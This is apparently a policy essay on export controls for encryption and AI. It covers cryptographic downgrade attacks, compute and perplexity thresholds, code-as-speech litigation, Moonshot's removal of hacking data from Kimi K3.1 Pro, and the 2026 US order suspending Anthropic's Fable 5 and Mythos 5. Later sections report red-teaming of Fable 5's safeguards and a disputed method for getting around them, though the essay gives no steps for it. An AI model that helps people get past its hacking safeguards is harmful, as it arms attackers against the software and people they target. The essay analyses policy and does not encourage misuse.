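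Some of them used short public keys. A public key lets two computers set up a shared secret without having communicated before. An attacker breaks one by solving a mathematical problem, which is much faster than trying every possible key, so public keys have to be longer. Export-grade public keys had 512 bits.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues describe in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). They had tested widely used encryption programs by sending them messages in unexpected orders to see which they wrongly accepted. Some browsers accepted an export-grade key even though they had asked for a strong one. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could therefore ask the server for the weak key, pass it to the browser and break it. Breaking a 512-bit key took several hours on rented computers and cost around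 $100. Many servers kept the same weak key until they were restarted, so an attacker could break it once and reuse the result. A University of Michigan team scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply such a key.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) described Logjam, an attack on a different method of agreeing on keys, called Diffie-Hellman. Logjam exploited a flaw in the web's encryption protocol. The server's signed reply did not state which strength it had chosen, so an attacker could request the export-grade version without the browser noticing. Diffie-Hellman uses a large prime number, and most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Among the million most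 popular websites, 8.4% of secure domains accepted the export-grade method.

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) described a third attack, which used SSLv2, an obsolete protocol from 1995 that some servers still supported. The attacker recorded modern, strongly encrypted connections and sent altered pieces of them to a server that accepted SSLv2 and used the same private key. The attacker then broke the 40-bit keys in the replies and learned enough to decrypt one of the recorded connections. A full attack took under eight hours and cost $440 in rented computing. The researchers estimated that 33% of all secure web servers were vulnerable.

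All three studies counted vulnerable servers, not actual break-ins. Export rules were only part of the cause, since FREAK needed a programming error and Logjam and DROWN needed protocol flaws. But these flaws made it practical to read people's traffic because servers still accepted keys that designers had made short to satisfy the export limits. Some of the people at risk were Americans, whom the limits were never meant to affect.

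A limit on training compute would not cause the same kind of damage. A company that stops training just short of the limit has a somewhat weaker model, but this does not weaken larger models. Encryption limits caused damage because they required a weak protective product, and companies then made strong products compatible with it. A similar problem could arise if a rule required AI companies to build weaker versions of security tools for foreign customers.

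### The AI entry of January 2025

Entry 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. Studies had shown that, for a given design, models trained with more operations tend to perform better. Developers also budget operations before training begins, so they know early whether a model will reach the threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

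BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations mainly because models trained with less compute were already stored all over the world and foreign companies offered comparable ones, so controlling them would have been ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The threshold was therefore based on the limit of what existed in January 2025 and not on a test showing that models become dangerous at that point.

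Exporters would have needed a license to send covered weights anywhere in the world, although BIS created an exception for companies that met security conditions and were based in the United States or one of 18 partner countries and territories. The entry did not restrict foreign customers from using a model over a network.

BIS gave an example that leads to a simple formula for counting the operations. Suppose a model has N parameters (weights), and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a piece of data, for a total of 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters to bring the model's output closer to the right answer takes about 4N more, making about 6N for each piece of data. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations.

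Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Training Llama 3.1 405B took a little over a third of the limit of 10^26 operations. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens of training data to reach the limit. The export control entry would not have covered Llama 3.1 anyway, because Meta had published its weights.

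This test is clearer than the definition of intrusion software. A developer needs to know the size of its model and of its training data, and nobody has to decide what a program's "standard execution path" is. The complications came from the notes to the entry, which were meant to stop developers from evading the threshold and to keep the control from becoming pointless.

One note covered distillation and other training on model-written text. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and spends a fifth of them on unpublished text from a model with unpublished weights that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The total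 is at least 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the new model over the threshold even though neither model would have exceeded it alone. A company that bought the text from a competitor might not know how many operations to add.

Another note excluded any model trained with fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model. If matching the best open-weight model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could export unpublished weights trained with fewer than that without a license. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a better one was free. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) described the threshold as floating upward with published models. A foreign company could therefore have loosened the American control by releasing the weights of a model more capable than any already published.

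To give exporters certainty, the note added that better training methods should not lower this number. If the exclusion had stood at 3 × 10^26 operations and someone had then published a way to train an equally good model with 2 × 10^25, the exclusion would have stayed at 3 × 10^26, so companies would not have lost it.

But the exclusion brought back some of the uncertainty that the number was supposed to remove, because anyone using it had to judge which published model was the most capable "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The entry did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. Exporters could rely on government guidance, if any existed, or ask BIS to classify their model. The National Law Review suggested that companies might find self-classification daunting.

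A third test covered companies that downloaded published weights, trained them further and kept the result private. BIS wanted to leave room for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a company adapts a model to its needs with a little extra training. The entry therefore did not cover such a model unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25% of the number in the floating exclusion, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself said 2.5 × 10^25.)

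For example, suppose a hospital company starts with a published model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^24 to train it on medical records. The total is over the main threshold, but the addition is small enough that the company can export the model without a license. If a company instead starts with Llama 3.1 and adds 7 × 10^25 operations, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26 and the addition is well above 2.5 × 10^25. That model needs a license unless the floating exclusion has risen far enough to cover it.

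Companies were to begin complying with the rule in May 2025, but that month the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The entry stayed on the control list until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the rule and stated that it had "never been enforced". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the rescission removed entry 4E091. We therefore know from its text how the entry would have classified models, but not whether companies could have applied the notes or whether the control would have kept any weights from spreading.

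BIS continued to use numbers for hardware. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to a data center that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which equals about 2,500 chips that just meet the main speed test in US controls on advanced chips. A chip's speed is much easier to establish than a model's abilities, but this threshold will also need revision as chips improve.

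### How a fixed line ages

A limit on key length becomes less useful as computers get faster. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, an attacker can break keys one bit longer each time for the same money, and the advantage of a 56-bit key over a 40-bit key lasts about 24 years. A training-compute threshold for AI becomes less useful for the same reason, and also because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so abilities that once required a model above the threshold become possible below it.

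In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months.

If that rate continued after January 2025, a developer in December 2026 could match a 10^26-operation model with about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, one seventh as many. The developer would need about 4 × 10^24 operations at the fast end of the range and 3 × 10^25 at the slow end. After four years at the central rate, the developer would need one sixty-fourth of the original amount.

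The rate may well be higher now than an estimate based on data through 2023 would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Part of this growth comes from larger training runs, so it does not translate directly into a faster halving time.

BIS could have lowered the threshold every year to keep covering the same abilities, but each reduction would have been harder to justify. A threshold of 1.4 × 10^25 operations would be below the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta used in 2024 to train a model it then gave away. Many more companies, including foreign ones, can afford training runs of that size. As the threshold fell, the control would therefore cover more and more models that are also available elsewhere. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but covers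 only the newest abilities, and only until they become cheaper. This could still be useful to a government that wants a year or two to fix software flaws and prepare other defenses.

Another weakness of the line is that companies can make a model more capable after its initial training, or by letting it do more computing each time it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that laws on advanced AI largely assume that scaling up initial training drives progress, even as companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. Entry 4E091 partly avoided this problem because it counted all training, including later stages, but it did not count the computing a model uses to answer questions. Two buyers with the same weights could get quite different results if one had far more chips.

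### A limit based on predicting text

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed another number to define capability, this time for a voluntary pause in development rather than an export control. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, called for AI developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct token a probability of one half on average, its perplexity is two, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss, so a perplexity of two is a loss of about 0.69. They measure it after pretraining, the first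 stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute. It falls when a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain its models, even if the number of operations does not rise. A limit based on perplexity would therefore not become outdated in the way described above, at least for improvements in pretraining.

OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers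 to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to stop at a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the tools that now read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) studies the 13 measurements that OpenAI published. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. Companies that want to agree on a limit in this range therefore have little time to do so.

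On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Their essay suggested perplexity as the measure but did not name an outside body to check compliance. The Rupture Brief reports that they also disclosed a September pause in the training and evaluation of OpenAI's top models.

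Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback is that each company measures its models on its own code. If OpenAI's code is more repetitive than Anthropic's, for instance, an equally good model will get a lower loss at OpenAI.

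Even on a shared test, the usual loss figures would not be comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as a single token, so its loss per token is about 1.39. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, so its average loss per token is about 0.69. The models predict the word equally well, but the second appears much better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to a limit than they are. Companies could solve this part of the problem by measuring loss per character on the same text.

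Kaplan's more serious objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A limit on loss would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 alike. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that the later model o3 scores 149 with roughly the same loss.

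If such a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would also have a strong reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The old entry 4E091 handled this better because it counted the operations used in every stage of training. However, it did not account for gains in efficiency, which perplexity does capture for pretraining.

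Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores for open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If this held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov doubts that the result applies so directly, especially since a cap would push companies to look for improvements elsewhere, which could make the remaining progress faster than estimated.

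Companies could also evade a limit on purpose. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still consider perplexity harder to manipulate than a company's promise to make a convincing case for safety, because perplexity is at least a concrete measurement.

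Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and of accounting for progress outside pretraining. He also notes that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. Some text is impossible to predict, so loss has to stop falling somewhere, and a drop of 0.01 might matter much more near that point than it did years earlier. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be worth having as one part of a larger system, but that other ways of slowing development would work better. Kaplan wants to add outside evaluators who work inside the companies, so that the judgment of people who can test the finished model would count as well as the number.

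## Published code, free speech and open model weights

Publication is the largest gap in any control on code, because a developer can usually escape the control by publishing the program or model. Under the AI entry of January 2025, an American company would have needed a license to send its most advanced weights to one laboratory in Brazil, but not to post them for anyone to download, including the Chinese and Russian armed forces.

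Governments deliberately exempted published material from export controls. Researchers in different countries need to read and check each other's work, and few projects could continue if they had to apply for a license for every paper. Controlling material that is already public would also burden exporters who obey the law without stopping foreign armies from downloading it. The United States has a constitutional reason too, since the First Amendment protects the freedom to publish. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions law has a similar exemption for "informational materials", and that both exemptions reflect this freedom.

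The US government once tried to close the gap for encryption. In the 1970s, academics began to publish important work on the subject, which until then had been almost entirely military. According to Diffie and Landau, officials wanted the kind of power they claimed over nuclear weapons research, where information is secret from the moment someone writes it down. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for its opinion. Officials concluded that they could not control research but could still control products, which they did through export rules. This worked as long as publishing an idea and shipping a product were different acts, but publishing software can be both.

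### PGP on disk and on paper

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people copied it onto the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The US government still classed encryption as a munition, and nobody had applied for an export license. From 1992 PGP used 128-bit keys, when fast export approval was available only for keys of up to 40 bits.

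Customs officials began an investigation in 1993, and a federal grand jury in San Jose looked into the case for more than a year. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped it without bringing charges or giving a reason.

By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Someone abroad could buy the book, scan it and rebuild the program, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version in 1997. The government never challenged the book. Diffie and Landau suggest that the case ended because it would have been hard to prosecute someone for spreading a program that any bookshop could legally export. That is plausible, but prosecutors would also have had to prove that Zimmermann, and not someone who copied his program, was responsible for sending it abroad.

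No court ruled on PGP, so the case set no precedent. Copies had been circulating abroad for well over a year when the investigation began, so a conviction would not have reversed the program's spread.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three lawsuits in the 1990s asked courts to decide whether the government could require a license for publishing encryption code.

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code. The department replied that it had no authority over the book. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classed it as a munition because a computer could compile its files into a working program. Karn sued, and in March 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. The judge assumed that the code was speech but found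 that the control targeted what the code could do, not any idea it expressed. While Karn's appeal was pending, the government moved most encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the free speech question.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function (a tool for checking whether data has changed) into a system for encrypting messages. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. A federal district judge ruled in his favor, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited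 discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew this opinion, telling courts in the circuit not to cite it as precedent, though people still cite it as the decision that established code as speech. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and a judge dismissed that case in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the disputed parts against him. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI, Mark and Scher (2025) correctly say that *Bernstein* binds no other court, but they attribute this to the government withdrawing the case rather than the court withdrawing its opinion.

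Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but needed a license for the electronic version, because it contained code. He sued and lost in the district court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, and no court went on to decide whether the licensing system was constitutional.

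These cases settled less than their reputation suggests. In *Junger*, the only one that left an appeals court opinion standing, the court held that source code is speech but did not decide whether the government may require a license for it. The government ended the dispute by changing its rules, partly because of commercial pressure against the key-length limits, so its opponents never won a binding ruling.

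Later courts have mostly accepted that code can be speech and still upheld restrictions on what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. Mark and Scher also describe an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. The court let the prosecution go ahead despite his argument that code is speech.

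### The current rule and its two exceptions

The current US rule, *§ 734.7 Published* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), exempts unclassified software and technology that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, even if getting it requires a paid subscription. It also lets an author send a manuscript, data set or algorithm to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers before publication, if the author intends to make it public once it is accepted.

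An item is published in this sense only if people may freely pass it on. A company that lets people download an AI model's weights only if they promise not to share them has therefore not published the weights, however many people accept those terms.

One exception to the rule is that an encryption program stays under control if a company gives it away but keeps the source code secret. Under BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, public source code is free of the export rules even if companies must pay to use it in commercial products. The January 2000 rule was stricter and gave open-source treatment only to code without such fees (Federal Register, 2000).

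A developer still has a duty to notify the government if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that the developer has neither published nor taken from a recognized standard. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography*, a guide for open-source projects, explains that the developer may have to email the code's web address to BIS and the NSA. The developer does not need approval or a reply from either agency to release the code.

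BIS also states in its encryption rule that it controls encryption software because of its "functional capacity" to encrypt information, not because of any ideas it contains. This is the government's answer to the free-speech argument, and the wording goes back to an order that President Clinton signed in November 1996, while *Bernstein* was in court.

The other exception covers files for making guns, which require permission. In May 2013 the group Defense Distributed posted plans for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times and copied them to other sites. Years of lawsuits followed. The government agreed in 2018 to let the group post its files, but several states persuaded a judge to block the agreement.

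In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. BIS said it was not deregulating them and would require a license for exports to every country. But the move would have brought gun files under the exclusion for published material, allowing anyone to post them without a license, so BIS added an exception. It requires a license to post a file that is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool and would produce a gun or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. According to the Federal Register (2021), the transfer of these files took full effect in May 2021, after an appeals court lifted an injunction. The court based its decision on limits to judicial review and did not decide the free-speech question.

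The gun exception is narrow. It applies to one kind of product and covers files that a machine can use directly, but not books, drawings or explanations of how guns work. But it shows that BIS chose to create the published exclusion and can change it. An agency that wanted to control open weights could write a similar exception, for example for weights that anyone can download and run and that score above a set level on a test of hacking ability.

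In 2025, BIS chose not to control open-weight models. National Law Review explains that entry 4E091 left them out because published technology was already outside the regulations. To include them, BIS would have had to create a new exception to that exclusion and then defend the exception against the argument that weights are speech.

### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, but not the weights. People write these algorithms in programming languages such as Python, teach them in courses and discuss them with colleagues. The weights are calculated rather than written by people. There may be trillions of them, and engineers do not discuss them one by one. Their purpose is to tell a machine what to do. In this respect they resemble compiled object code more than the source code that Bernstein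 and Junger wanted to publish.

This comparison is sensible, but it has less legal support than Mark and Scher suggest. They write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the panel left that question open because Bernstein had asked only about source code. The court also later withdrew the opinion.

Speech also probably does not have to be readable by humans. A music file is a list of numbers that only a machine can interpret, but a government that banned a song could not defend the ban by saying it covered only the file. The better argument against protecting weights as speech is that a music file contains something a musician meant to express, while a model's developer has no particular message in mind and cannot predict most of what the model will write.

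A defender of open release could reply that the weights still communicate something to other researchers, who examine them, modify them and publish what they find. Bernstein used Snuffle in a similar way. This argument would be stronger for a university group that released a small model with a paper on how it works than for a company that released a large model mainly to win customers.

Mark and Scher also consider an argument based on what models produce. They compare a model to a skyscraper. The architect may express an idea through the building's appearance, but the city can still require fire exits. An opponent of regulation would say that a language model's expression and function cannot be separated in this way, because its function is to produce expression. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text created with a model as the user's speech. American law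 also protects people's right to receive information, even foreign propaganda. A ban on releasing weights would therefore limit what people could write and read. One company suing over the June 2026 order against Anthropic has argued that a hosted model and its answers are "informational materials".

But a law can limit speech without being about speech. A rule against releasing a model that can break into computers would also stop people from using it to write poems, just as the order in *Corley* prevented people from studying the DVD program on the magazine's website. The government would need to show that it is regulating the model's effects. This would be easier for hacking than for biological weapons, because a hacking test can measure whether the model's code takes over another computer, while a test for weapons instructions has to judge text that a person would read.

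### Acting before release

A developer that discovers a serious problem in a hosted model can change the safeguards, close accounts or shut the model down. None of this works for weights that other people have already downloaded. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that the original developer loses much of its ability to monitor use or update safeguards once copies have spread. A restriction on open weights therefore has to take effect before release.

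American courts are especially suspicious of restrictions imposed before publication, which they call prior restraints. To forbid a particular publication outright, the government must show that the publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Supreme Court applied roughly this standard in 1971 when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If courts treated model weights as speech, the government would face its heaviest legal burden before the weights were released, which is the only time a restriction could work.

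The government has won such an order once in a comparable case. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The order lasted until a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher treat the order as a rare example of a court accepting that information was too dangerous to publish. Diffie and Landau think the government was almost certain to lose on appeal and dropped the case to avoid a ruling.

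Licensing faces a lower bar than an outright ban. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect when officials decide in advance whether someone may speak:

- clear standards for approving or refusing an application;
- a prompt decision;
- the possibility of going to court; and
- a requirement that the government justify a refusal.

They believe that a licensing system for AI models could meet these conditions, and that courts might not require them if the rules were neutral about what people say. They may be right about a new system that Congress designs for this purpose. Export licensing is a poor substitute, because the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion found that it lacked several of these safeguards, and Congress still exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

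If a court found that a rule targeted the content of speech, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest. This is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving conflicts. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that courts could accept the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons on similar grounds, but might find the risk of losing human control over AI too speculative.

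Developers can also withhold information voluntarily, which has sometimes made a difference. Mark and Scher recount that physicists in the United States withheld several papers on nuclear fission from 1940, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The secrecy worked because few people could do the experiment and those who could agreed to keep quiet. A developer of open models today has many competitors, and any of them may publish first.

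Some open-weight developers now offer a model on their own servers before they release the weights, which leaves time for testing. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, examined the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Moonshot AI made the model available on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. Eleven days is enough to discover a serious problem, but neither government could make Moonshot delay the release to fix it.

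### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, used a different safeguard for its next model, K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. The company offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers from October 23, 2026, and said it would release the weights by November 4.

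Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both when training the version it planned to release, but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also trained a version with the security material included to measure the difference.

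The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with normal protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose, which usually gives an attacker control. Constantin (2026) gives the results for four models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

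| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |

Removing everything labeled as security training doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still exploited four out of five known flaws. Its score was almost 48 points higher than K3's, compared with 57 points higher without the removal, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from better general programming ability. This supports the point that a control on models "specially designed" for hacking would miss most of the ability.

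The real effect of the removal may be larger than 9.5 points. A model that already solves nine tasks in ten cannot score much higher, so an easy test can understate the difference. The model also received a hint about a flaw that someone else had found, so the test measured how well it could write an exploit, not how well it could discover unknown flaws. Discovery might depend more on the missing material.

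It is also unclear how long the reduction would last. Anyone who has the weights can train them on exploits, many of which are public, and Moonshot's figures do not include the cost of restoring the missing ability. If restoring it takes a few days and a small budget, a criminal group or an intelligence agency could do so, and the removal would mainly affect casual users.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not claim to have made the model harmless. It also argued that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot's standard for release resembles the floating exclusion in the 2025 export rule, which exempted models no more capable than the best published one. Moonshot's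 is looser because it compares an open model with closed ones. The company that runs a closed model can watch for attacks and cut off the attacker, so an open model with the same abilities may do more harm. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported the British institute's finding that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A rule that let open models follow a few months behind closed ones would therefore permit roughly what already happens.

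The United States could not have imposed even this standard on a Chinese company's own release, but China might be able to. AsiaOne reports that about a week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules treat posting weights online as an export, Chinese developers may need permission for releases that American developers can make freely.

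## Access to a hosted model: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A government can act against a hosted model even after its release, because the developer still controls the weights and can shut the model down. The US government first used export law to do this in June 2026, against two models from Anthropic.

Anthropic shared its Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions in April 2026. The company warned that the model was too good at finding software flaws to distribute more widely, according to Fortune (2026). On June 9, Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 was the stronger of the two.

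### From release to withdrawal

Before the release, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that none of them found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company expected people to find narrower methods, so it monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to help catch them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

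At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to get a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

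Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign persons. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, such as a French student in Chicago. The company shut down both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

Talks began at once, with Anthropic's technical staff meeting Commerce Department officials on June 15 and Lutnick holding regular calls with the company. On June 26 he sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes at length. The letter lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the order, so for a few days the government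 allowed some use of the stronger model but none of the weaker one. This makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who was using the models, since they could vet a short list of organizations but not the general public.

Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable 5 went back online the next day. As Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

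- look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models; and
- report malicious activity to the government.

He added that the department could bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The three conditions concerned how Anthropic would run its models, not the nationality of its users, which suggests that the license requirement served mainly as leverage.

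### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarizes. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that the order was a last resort.

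Anthropic said that the method was narrow and had found only a few minor, known flaws. It said it had reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. According to the company, the government had given it only verbal evidence, and the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that a security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research and disputed that it was a bypass. Hoefer also cites a report, based on a single source, that officials were worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern. If the report is true, it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as the public model.

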